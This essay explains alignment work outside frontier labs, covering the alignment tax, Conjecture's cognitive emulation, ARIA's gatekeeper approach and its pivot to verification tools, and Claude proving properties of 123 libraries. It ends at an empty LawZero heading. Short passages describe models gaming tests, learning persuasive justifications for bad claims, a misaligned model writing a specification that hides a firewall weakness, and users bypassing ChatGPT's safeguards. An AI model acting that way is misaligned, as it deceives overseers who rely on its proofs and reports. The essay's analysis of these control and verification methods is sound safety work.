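# Building safer AI systems or influencing the frontier labs: two routes for alignment work outside the labs

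## What it means to work on alignment from outside the frontier labs

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of it happens inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest happens in non-profits, start-ups, universities and government agencies. Before researchers there get to any technical problem, they face the problem that other organizations own the systems they worry about.

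When a university researcher publishes a safer way to train a model, the risk from OpenAI's next model falls only if OpenAI adopts the method, customers leave OpenAI for a system that uses it, or a law requires OpenAI to use it or something at least as good. Every outside agenda (an alignment research programme at an organisation that is not a frontier lab) depends on one of these things happening. Some outsiders take the build route and develop a safer AI system, safety component or tool themselves. Others take the influence route and try to change what the frontier labs do, directly or through regulators and the public.

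Alignment also has a narrower sense, which comes from Paul Christiano. The interview podcast AXRP (2021) introduced him as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano counts an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it misreads an instruction or fails at the task. So an outsider could in principle build a very well aligned system that hardly anyone has a use for.

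### What it takes to train a frontier model

Developers make a model in stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text, images and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and with feedback that rewards good outputs. They then add components such as a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful content, and release the complete system. All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and few organisations can afford the amount needed for pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. By comparison, *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the British government's Advanced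 Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has total funding of £59m.

One cheaper way to get a capable model is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. But somebody must already have trained the teacher, so distillation spreads existing capabilities and does not directly advance the frontier, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Distillation alone will therefore not give an outsider a model that is both the best in the world and safer than its rivals.

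How a lab releases a model determines what outsiders can do with it. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders can only send queries to a closed model, which stays on the developer's servers. Researchers at LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, used open-weight models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families for an experiment that they could not have run through queries alone. They masked or added noise to the models' internal activations while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it had been. The models picked it out easily, often with perfect accuracy. These models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers would need a lab's cooperation to learn whether the finding carries over to a closed frontier model.

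A lab that adopts a safety idea from outside can enforce it on its own servers, but once a model's weights are public, other people can try to remove the safeguard.

Outsiders also often do not know what needs fixing. According to Bengio and colleagues, one gap in the evidence is that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least about those that companies run only internally.

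Increasingly, these systems are agents, which plan and take actions towards a goal, often through software tools. An agent consists of a model and surrounding code that gives it a memory, a web browser or a computer to operate. Whoever writes that code can put a check between the model and its tools, so people outside the labs can help make agents safer without training a model themselves.

### The alignment tax

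Whether a lab adopts an outside idea depends a good deal on what it would give up by doing so. This is usually called the alignment tax, the extra expense or lost performance that comes with choosing a safer system over a less safe one. In a reference entry on the term, markovial and Dakara stress that the tax includes extra developer time, extra compute and weaker performance as well as money. They describe two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs just as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. They expect the real tax to fall somewhere in between, which means that someone has to bear it.

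The standard reference for the term "alignment tax" is *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a talk that Christiano gave at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in 2019 and posted online that October. The talk splits the problem of making AI go well into making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world. In a comment on the post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that Christiano applies the tax to alignment and not to competence, and described it as "extra technical cost for safety".

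The worry is older than that talk. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the delay in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). The page compares two projects with the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner on the way to an unaligned superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% longer, or two years longer. He offered this as a statement for readers to vote on, and it isn't based on measurements. If it is even roughly right, though, anyone who asks a lab to take alignment seriously is asking it to finish later than a less careful competitor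 would.

Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* summarizes. One is to get companies to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping a group of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by improving algorithms that are already easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align.

Reducing the tax and getting labs to pay it only partly correspond to the two routes, building and influencing. A builder reduces the tax by making a safe system that performs well, but an outside researcher on the influence route also reduces it by giving the labs a safety method with a lower tax. A regulator who puts the same duty on every lab may not reduce the tax at all, but a lab no longer falls behind its rivals by paying it.

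### What an outsider can build, and whom an outsider can influence

The most ambitious thing to build is a system that people would use instead of a frontier lab's model. This doesn't require any lab's permission, but the system does need users, and it reduces the risk from existing models only to the extent that people stop running them.

Building a component for a system that others have trained is a more modest undertaking. One example is a guardrail, a separate check that estimates the harm an action may cause and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. The builder does not have to train an expensive model, but depends on the lab, or on a business that deploys the lab's model, to install the component and keep it switched on.

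Tools, by contrast, need not be part of the finished system. People use them to make or check their own systems. One example is formal verification software, which uses machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a written specification. Tools can spread widely without any agreement between their makers and the labs, but their makers then have little say in how people use them.

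Outsiders who want to influence the labs can most directly reach their technical staff, who read papers and reuse code. If a method is good and takes few resources, staff can often try it without anyone having to persuade leadership. Leadership decides how much compute goes to safety work, whether a model ships, and whether outside testers get access. Outsiders can also appeal to regulators and the public. A regulator can bind every company in its jurisdiction, including those with no interest in safety, but usually needs some sign that voters care.

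Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. When they wrote in February 2026, most risk management of this kind was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Much therefore still depended on the leadership of those companies.

Five organisations that often come up in this debate fit the scheme as follows. Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed a replacement system in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The system would be made of bounded steps that people can read and correct, and Conjecture accepted that it would be less powerful than superintelligence. ARIA makes tools, in the form of an open-source kit with which AI agents can produce formally verified software and models, and has given up an earlier plan to invest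 in specialised AI systems. LawZero is working on both a new kind of system and a component. It wants to train its Scientist AI to estimate what is true and not to pursue goals, and expects it to provide guardrails for other developers' agents. METR is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside a lab that tests the lab's models or reviews its safety claims. It reaches the labs' staff and leadership through risk assessments it has piloted with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it also informs the public and assists government bodies. ControlAI, a non-profit, tries to influence regulators and the public, and briefed more than 200 parliamentarians on the risks of superintelligence in little more than a year (*2025 Impact report*).

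Some people have done more than one of these kinds of work. Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture and now directs the American work of ControlAI, which campaigns for a law against developing superintelligence. Bengio conceived the Scientist AI and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up to inform their own policy.

### Cost, competitiveness and leverage

A mathematical toolkit and a briefing for members of parliament are hard to compare. Three measures help, and they can point in different directions.

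A project's cost is the money, compute, skilled labour and time it uses. Time counts because a five-year project has to deal with whatever models the labs are training by then.

Competitiveness is how well a safer system compares with the less safe one that people could choose instead. It is the alignment tax from the customer's point of view, so a safer system with a low tax competes well. A system meant to replace a less safe one competes on ability, speed and price. A guardrail competes on how little it slows the agent down and how few harmless actions it blocks by mistake. Competitiveness also matters when trying to influence labs, since a lab considering a safety practice will ask what its rivals gain by skipping it.

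Leverage is how much risk a project removes across all frontier AI for each unit of money or work spent. As a rough formula:

leverage = (share of frontier AI that the project reaches × fraction of the risk it removes there) ÷ cost

Two hypothetical projects show how leverage depends on the share of frontier AI a project reaches. One team spends $500 million on an AI assistant that is perfectly safe but slower than the labs' models and worse at programming. Nobody who uses those models switches to it, so the project reaches none of frontier AI and has no leverage, however good the engineering. Another team spends $1 million on a test that finds one dangerous fault in agents. The fault accounts for 2% of the risk from each lab's systems, and labs that together have half of all frontier AI run the test and fix the fault. This reduces total risk by 1%. If those labs had ignored the test, it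 would also have had no leverage.

If the safe assistant improves until it takes over a tenth of what people do with frontier models, it removes 10% of the risk for $500 million, or 0.02% per million dollars. The test still removes fifty times as much risk per dollar, but the assistant removes ten times as much in total. Someone who thinks the danger is mostly a matter of many small faults will look at the risk removed per dollar, while someone who thinks no number of small fixes will make the present kind of system safe has reason to care more about the total.

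The formula also assumes that risk is proportional to use, which may be wrong. If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, moving a tenth of the world's users to a safe assistant might remove far less than a tenth of the risk, because the dangerous system would still be running. Similarly, a test that half the labs run might remove far less than half the risk if the dangerous system is at a lab that doesn't run it.

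## Conjecture's case for a different kind of AI system

Frontier labs can make their models more capable without understanding them any better, and Conjecture thinks this is reason enough to replace the whole design. Two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, contrast AI with other engineering in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). Someone who builds a faster aeroplane than anyone else probably understands aeroplanes better. A software team that keeps adding features to code it doesn't understand ends up with a program too brittle to extend. An AI lab can keep improving its models without understanding them, because more data will often produce a more capable model.

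Leahy and Alfour don't think testing makes up for this. They retell an anecdote from a former Oracle employee about a database with millions of lines of tangled code. After every change, the engineers had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then work through thousands of failures. Leahy and Alfour say AI developers face a harder problem, because Oracle's engineers could at least test one piece of code by itself, whereas nobody knows how to do that for each part of a neural network. They add that fixing a model's result on one evaluation often breaks its result on another.

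*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the post that introduced Conjecture's plan, argues that developers cannot tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous. For example, people kept finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after OpenAI released it. Ordinary laws also assume that whoever must obey them has roughly human abilities, and a developer who can't predict a model's abilities can't promise that they will stay roughly human. Conjecture concludes that there is no safe way to build autonomous black-box systems and scale them to superintelligence.

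Conjecture's alternative is cognitive emulation, or CoEm, in which each small, checkable step follows human reasoning. For example, a CoEm system that plays chess well should do so for the same reasons a person does, whatever code or network carries out each step. Conjecture does not want to simulate neurons or copy a particular brain.

The plan's greatest attraction is probably that it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first. In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first two years, Leahy (2024) separates control from the much harder problem of alignment. To control a system, its developers have to know what it can and cannot do, and it has to do exactly what they tell it, but it doesn't have to share their goals. Conjecture accepts that someone could still use a controllable system to do harm, because it would rather deal with misuse than with a machine whose goals nobody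 chose. It then hopes to use these limited systems to speed up research on aligning stronger ones.

### From a task to a set of checkable steps

Leahy and Alfour want to automate the sort of work you could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. Suppose a company wants to automate its expense claims. It could give an agent the receipts, the travel policy and access to the payment system, and see how well the agent does. Under cognitive emulation, the developers would first write down how a competent clerk does the job. The clerk reads the date and amount, decides what kind of expense it is, looks up the limit, checks the amount against it, and either pays the claim or asks a manager.

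Ordinary software can look up the limit and make the comparison. The developers need language models only to read the receipt and classify the expense. They can train a narrow model for each of these steps and test it on receipts with known answers. Leahy says Conjecture makes such building blocks by fine-tuning models (training them further on selected examples), using synthetic data, and writing software around them. It then combines the blocks to do more complex tasks. Leahy grants that the resulting system may write worse poetry than GPT-4, but says it will carry out ten simple tasks in order, every time.

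Some arithmetic shows why the reliability of a single step matters so much. Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that one failed step spoils the result, and that the steps fail independently of one another. The chance of completing the task is then the reliability of one step raised to the 50th power:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

0.9999^50 ≈ 0.995

So steps that work 99% of the time complete the task only about 60% of the time, and steps that work 99.99% of the time complete it about 99.5% of the time. With the more reliable steps, the developers could attempt a 5,000-step task and still have a 60% chance of success.

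Checks can make up much of the difference. Suppose each step is 99% reliable, and a check catches nine in ten errors and never rejects a correct answer. If the system repeats a step whenever an answer fails the check, about one accepted answer in a thousand is wrong, and the 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time.

Real errors are often correlated, though. A model that misreads one airline's receipt will probably misread that airline's next receipt too. And if the developers forgot that the clerk also looks for duplicate claims, the company can pay a claim twice even when every step works correctly.

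That is one reason to keep a person involved. Leahy and Alfour write that developers can review the code before it runs, monitor it and pause it while it runs, or afterwards read the record of what it did. In the expense example, an auditor could see that the system had classified a hotel bill as a meal and correct that step without retraining anything else.

The system also has to gain new skills, and Leahy and Alfour take their inspiration for this from Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs for tasks such as making a chest, rather than acting in the game directly. Later programs could reuse earlier ones, so the system gained skills in a form that people could read. But the library of programs soon got messy. It came to include one for catching exactly five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Leahy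 and Alfour think keeping such a library clean is the main problem to solve before a system can take on a wide range of tasks.

When a step is too hard to break down further, the model itself has to learn something new. The roadmap's most ambitious idea for this is an "empty" language model, which developers would first train on patterns of language without facts. They would then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. Conjecture could not afford to train one, so it worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress on this research but called it highly speculative.

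### What the design leaves out

Conjecture defines cognitive emulation partly by four things it avoids, one of which is uncapped scaling. Developers build a library of human-level routines that run on smaller, purpose-built models, instead of relying on the most intelligent model they can get. The design also has no autonomous agents or swarms of agents. A person works with a system that can build a new module for any task a human could do, and stays involved as it runs.

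Conjecture also avoids big black boxes, so developers write human reasoning down explicitly and use the most specific model that can do each part. Finally, it avoids end-to-end optimisation, in which developers train one network to go from input to action and reward it for the outcome. Conjecture accepts gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, as a way for a model to learn about the world. But it objects to using gradient descent to produce a system's whole behaviour, because the developers then don't understand where the system's goals came from. If our hypothetical company rewarded a single network whenever managers accepted its decisions, the network might learn to write persuasive justifications for bad claims.

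All four restrictions have drawbacks. An agent that doesn't wait for a person will usually finish sooner, and a lab that can train a larger model doesn't have to pay experts to write down how they think. Conjecture itself said that its approach was a slower way to reach general AI.

### Is it competitive, and is it really transparent?

Readers of the 2023 proposal doubted that it could compete with end-to-end learning. One thought it resembled earlier attempts to build AI, which worked badly until researchers switched to neural networks. Another said that a small organisation does most good by making components that others can adopt, and that cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. A third replied that the field neglects this kind of long shot. Another argument for the proposal was that a competitor to the human genome project started about seven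 years late, used different technology and finished at about the same time. Conjecture's task is different because it has to catch up with models that keep improving, while the genome stayed the same length as both teams worked on it.

Leahy argues that businesses want AI that carries out instructions exactly, and have little use for AI that is brilliant but erratic. This is plausible for processing expense claims but less convincing for scientific research, where people may put up with many failures in return for one good idea. The advantage of AI that follows instructions exactly also shrinks as frontier models become more reliable. ARIA dropped its own plan for specialised AI in 2025, partly because it expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

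The other main doubt was whether a system that imitates human thought would be any easier to understand. One chess player wrote that most of their ability to find good moves came from an intuition they couldn't explain, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, seemed to play much the same way. If so, a faithful copy of human chess would contain a black box too. Conjecture had already conceded part of this. It used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anybody knowing how, counted much of human intuition as Magic, and expected to need some in its own systems. It proposed to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. It compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to label any section of code that lacks the usual memory-safety guarantees.

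Labelling helps when the opaque step is small. If a model only decides whether a receipt is for a meal or a hotel, the worst it can do is choose the wrong one. But a system for designing a new drug might have forty readable steps for handling data and one opaque step that proposes the molecule. A reviewer who reads the forty steps will learn very little about why the system chose that molecule. Another reader made the related point that splitting a system into components doesn't make it interpretable in general, so somebody has to show that a particular architecture is.

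Human-level steps don't necessarily add up to a human-level system either. One critic pointed out that a single emulated worker running at human speed is roughly equivalent to a new hire, while a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different kind of system. Conjecture's standard was that replacing the people in any scheme with CoEms should not drastically change its behavior. It seems doubtful that a system running at a thousand times human speed could meet that standard, and no person could review its work as it happened. Slowing the system down would allow review, but it would also remove much of the reason for building it.

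The project may also take too long. A reader with a background in neuroscience guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years, while mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. That estimate partly concerned systems modelled on the circuits of the brain, which Conjecture wasn't proposing. But the worry applies to any slower route, and the 2024 roadmap doesn't resolve it. Leahy and Alfour say their plan assumes humanity will choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and they refer readers to a separate policy proposal for achieving that. Conjecture's version of the build route therefore needs the influence route to succeed as well, for instance through the kind of law that ControlAI campaigns for.

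### What Conjecture has released

Conjecture withheld most technical details of its proposal in 2023 because other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could, and several readers complained that they couldn't tell what research the proposal involved. A year later Leahy wrote that the company had 20 people, was "all in" on cognitive emulation, and was working with its first enterprise customers. Leahy also claimed that the company's building blocks performed their tasks with "perfect accuracy", but didn't say what the tasks were or how often Conjecture had tested the building blocks.

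Supporting such a claim takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a step works at least 99.99% of the time, a tester would need about 30,000 successes in a row, on cases like those the step will handle in use. The 2024 roadmap includes no such measurements and no comparison with a frontier model on the same task.

It does describe a product called Tactics. Developers use the platform to write short programs that call a language model, sometimes in a single line, and get a working web service without setting up a server or database. Conjecture also designed a programming language for it, called CTAC. One inspiration was a language for writing mathematical proofs in which a single keyword tries a step and undoes all its effects if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour called CTAC an "early proof of concept". Conjecture's tutorials, published that December, showed users how to build a text-based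 game and a copy of the web game *Infinite Craft*.

Tactics belongs to the early part of a five-phase roadmap that ends with cognitive emulation, though Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on that last phase too. Tactics is a tool, not a replacement for frontier models. It runs on other companies' models, and Conjecture advertises that users can easily switch between providers. The model that a Tactics program calls is still a black box, although the program itself may be easy to read.

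By August 2025, Conjecture's *Tactics* page was advertising for new partners and offering custom systems to "select enterprise partners". It listed no customers or performance figures. The page is too old to show whether the company is still developing cognitive emulation in late 2026, but Leahy now works on ControlAI's campaigns.

One online list of grants includes an award from ARIA to Conjecture in April 2025. ARIA's programme page and funding calls don't confirm it, but the date matches a call for proposals from ARIA (2025). The call offered up to five teams enough money for one or two full-time staff to spend three and a half months writing a longer proposal. That June, ARIA said it had funded "a handful of teams" but didn't name them. If Conjecture was one of them, the grant was for planning a machine-learning project that ARIA cancelled later that year, and it isn't evidence that cognitive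 emulation works.

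## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and why it stopped building its own models

Conjecture wanted to replace opaque AI models with steps people can read. ARIA distrusted opaque models too, but its Safeguarded AI programme planned to keep using them. Before running an AI system, developers would prove that it would stay within agreed limits where it was deployed. If the proof held, nobody would need to understand how the system reached its decisions.

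Tests can't give that kind of assurance. They can show that a model has a problem, but finding no dangerous answers is much weaker evidence that it's safe, because users will ask other questions and build the model into software that calls it in ways nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it over several months.

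ARIA therefore wanted a claim about every situation in a stated range:

for every starting condition C in the family I, P(unsafe behaviour | C) ≤ p

The family can contain infinitely many conditions, so no amount of testing will cover it, but a proof can.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, called this arrangement a gatekeeper because it lets an AI system act only after a proof shows that the system meets a formal safety specification. Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors use the broader name "guaranteed safe AI" for any design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

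ARIA suggested balancing an electricity grid as one application. For example, a grid operator might want an AI controller to decide every five minutes how much power a set of batteries should store or release.

The operator's engineers first write the world model. It needs equations for how the grid's frequency changes when supply and demand differ, and figures for how often power lines fail. AI assistants pull numbers from spreadsheets and scientific papers and propose additions, and people review every change. The engineers can't predict when each household will boil a kettle, so they can give a range of possible demand and require the proof to hold for every value in it.

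The engineers then write the specification. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, so they might require a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of the frequency leaving the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz. One of ARIA's sample specifications set the same limit on the chance that the controller harms somebody who would have been fine if the controller had done nothing.

The developers then train a controller, starting from a frontier model. ARIA was willing to let the controller become far more capable than any person, but wanted to keep the assistants that draft the world model and the specification at roughly human level, presumably because people have to audit what those assistants write.

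Another AI system searches for the proof. One method that ARIA hoped to use involves finding a function B that gives a number for every state of the grid and has these properties:

- B is never negative, and is at most 0.0001 in every permitted starting state.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- Whatever state the grid is in, the controller's next action doesn't raise the expected value of B.

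Together these guarantee that the grid has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. By the same reasoning, if a gambler starts with £1, can't borrow, and only plays games that are fair or worse, their chance of ever holding £10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000.

Finding B may take a very capable AI system, but a much simpler program can check it, and ARIA wanted that program to be simple enough for people to verify. So it can be reasonable to use proofs from an AI system that nobody trusts. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the model try again. When a controller fails, the verifier can also return the case in which it failed, such as a windless evening with a broken power line, and the developers can add it to the training.

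The controller starts running the grid only then. ARIA's plan also allowed for a second safeguard during operation. Before each action, the system checks that a simple backup controller could return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The backup doesn't have to run the grid cheaply or well, only safely.

### What if the world model is wrong?

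A proof about the grid covers only the equations that engineers wrote to describe it. If the engineers left out one of the ways that power lines fail, the controller can black out a city without violating anything the checker verified.

The specification can be wrong too. A system could keep the frequency near 50 hertz by cutting off half the customers whenever demand rises, and one that is good at finding solutions may well do this unless the specification forbids it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem. A measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once an AI system optimises for the measure. Engineers can add rules for a power grid, but there is no agreed formal definition of "harmful advice" for a chatbot.

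One of their replies is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a controller with a proof of safety over n steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Our grid controller makes 105,120 decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the probability that the controller stays safe for the whole year is at least 90%. If ε is one in ten thousand, that lower bound falls to about 0.003%, which makes the proof practically useless. The proof's usefulness therefore depends almost entirely on ε, which the operator has to estimate from experience because it can't be derived from the proof.

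Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system has to carry out complicated plans reliably before it can threaten humanity, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This shows at most that an AI system could have an accurate model, not that people could read and audit it. They also expect that modelling human behaviour may mean giving up either accuracy or readability.

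Their point that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world is more convincing. In a world model, the assumptions are at least written down, so a regulator can read that the grid model allows for no more than two broken lines at once, and object. The assumptions behind a set of test questions are much harder to find. If the grid's sensors report something the model rules out, the operator can also switch to the backup controller before the wrong assumption does much damage.

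This works well for a power grid, which has familiar physics and plenty of sensors, but badly for a general-purpose assistant, whose world model would have to cover everyone it talks to. ARIA therefore looked for applications with settled science, good measurements and no extreme sensitivity to small changes, where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. As a result, the method works best in areas where frontier AI is probably least dangerous.

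### The demonstration as an argument

A safer grid controller would do little about the AI systems that frontier labs deploy elsewhere. ARIA's larger hope was to change what people believe is possible by refuting three claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI system trained to meet such a specification couldn't compete, and that nobody would use one even if it could. If working systems refuted all three, scientists around the world might agree that developers could get enough value from powerful AI while using it only inside gatekeepers. The countries and companies in the AI race could then agree to use it only that way.

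ARIA supported this with a small model from game theory. Two players each choose either the safe design or mainstream AI. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident that leaves both players with nothing, against 0.6% for the safe design. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time. ARIA also assumed that the safe route would take ten years, and that the safe design would yield about 17% of mainstream AI's economic value during that time. On a scale where 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident, a player can expect these payoffs:

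| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by matching its rival, whether the rival chooses the safe design or mainstream AI. On these figures, a player should choose the safe design only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. The plan therefore needed a consensus as well as a good product.

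The result is sensitive to the 50% figure, which ARIA chose as the least confident estimate, not from evidence about accidents. If the other assumptions stay the same, a player who puts the risk below about 34% does better by racing, even against a rival who has chosen the safe design. Impressive results on a power grid would not be enough to change the mind of a lab that puts the risk at 10%.

### How the programme changed

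In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for an £18m grant to do the machine-learning part of the plan. A single British non-profit would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers. The work would take place in a secure facility because ARIA thought these capabilities could do harm if they leaked. ARIA cared at least as much about governance as about machine learning. Bidders had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation. They also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders.

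No team got the grant. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that shortly before applications closed he had come to think ARIA would probably select nobody. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

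ARIA then changed its plans for applications. It had already paid teams to study where gatekeepers might be useful. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA let these first-phase projects finish but dropped the second phase, which would have used AI systems with safety guarantees in physical settings such as supply chains. It moved the focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began, took over as director.

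In May 2026, Ammann confirmed in a new thesis that the £18m had gone into tools. By then, ARIA had committed all the money for that part of the programme.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant because frontier models were improving so fast that the team would probably have spent two years on capabilities that the labs would soon produce anyway. This is a good reason for ARIA not to build its own models, but it isn't evidence for or against whether gatekeepers work.

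The next reason is that, according to Ammann, international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. In the game above, players who don't expect their rivals to choose the safe design will race, however well the grid controller performs. ARIA could still have built the demonstration, but it would have lost most of its purpose.

ARIA also concluded that it had been wrong to hope that developers might keep high-risk dual-use AI (AI useful for both good and harmful purposes) out of public hands. A gatekeeper protects people only if nobody can bypass it to use the AI system. Once anyone can download a comparable model, someone who wants to attack a power grid can use that model without a safety proof. It then makes more sense to protect the grid's software against attack, which ARIA decided to work on.

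ARIA cancelled the work that would have tested whether a controller with a certified limit on its risk could outperform an ordinary one. That question is still open, so none of this shows that guaranteed safety is unworkable.

### Tools for other people's models

The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to write software and prove that it meets its specification. Ammann argues that today's proof tools suit human users and would hold such agents back. ARIA wants something closer to a database, which many agents can use at once and which can reject new work that lacks a valid proof. People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, because a proof checker does not check whether those are correct.

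Dalrymple's first choice for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, which exposes them to attack. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is an encouraging precedent. Its formally verified components held up when professional attackers tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter. By December 2026 ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would build components of this kind in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each one.

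Dalrymple also expected labs to train their models with the toolkit. A model that learns to program by passing tests can learn to write code that works only on those tests. A checker that requires a proof covering every case is much harder to cheat. Dalrymple called this arrangement a win for both sides, since better models would make the tools more valuable. The arrangement also moves ARIA some way from the build route towards the influence route. But ARIA would be helping to make frontier models more capable without any say in what the labs do with them.

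The programme now depends on those models behaving reasonably well. Ammann listed as an open question whether ARIA should assume frontier models will remain steerable through 2030. A checker will catch a false proof whoever wrote it. But if AI agents also draft the specifications, a misaligned model could propose one that omits a weakness in the firewall, and then supply a valid proof. A reviewer might notice the omission in a one-page specification, but probably not in a thousand-page one. The original plan reduced this danger by keeping the drafting models at roughly human level, but ARIA can't impose that limit on models the labs build.

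### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

ARIA's forecast about capabilities looks right so far. Less than a year after ARIA announced the cancellation, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). By comparison, verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years.

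The researchers began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a specification that requires the program to exit normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input up to 64 megabytes. Claude proved that 239 test programs meet this requirement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*.

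The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is too long for a person to read, but the Rocq proof checker can verify it. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

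This supports ARIA's decision to cancel the grant, but also makes it less obvious what the toolkit will add, since Anthropic and Theorem managed with an existing proof system.

The library proofs also fall well short of a gatekeeper. Their world model describes a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, both of which people designed and documented. The specification can be stated in one sentence, and it rules out crashes but not wrong answers. Claude went further with one piece of the Linux kernel, the zlib compression code, and proved that it follows the published standard, but that proof relied on a standard that already existed. A grid controller needs a model of weather and demand, and an agent that answers email needs a model of the people who read its replies, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide either model.

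Even in software, mistakes can survive in the parts that nobody verified. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents wrote their own version of zlib and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. The software then went through 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in the application code. The tests also found two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

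*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing what to model. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the zlib bugs support their argument. ARIA expects the same bottleneck and is funding better ways to review specifications. It has until the end of 2027, when the programme finishes, to show that a small team of people can review them as fast as AI agents produce the proofs.

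## LawZero's Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

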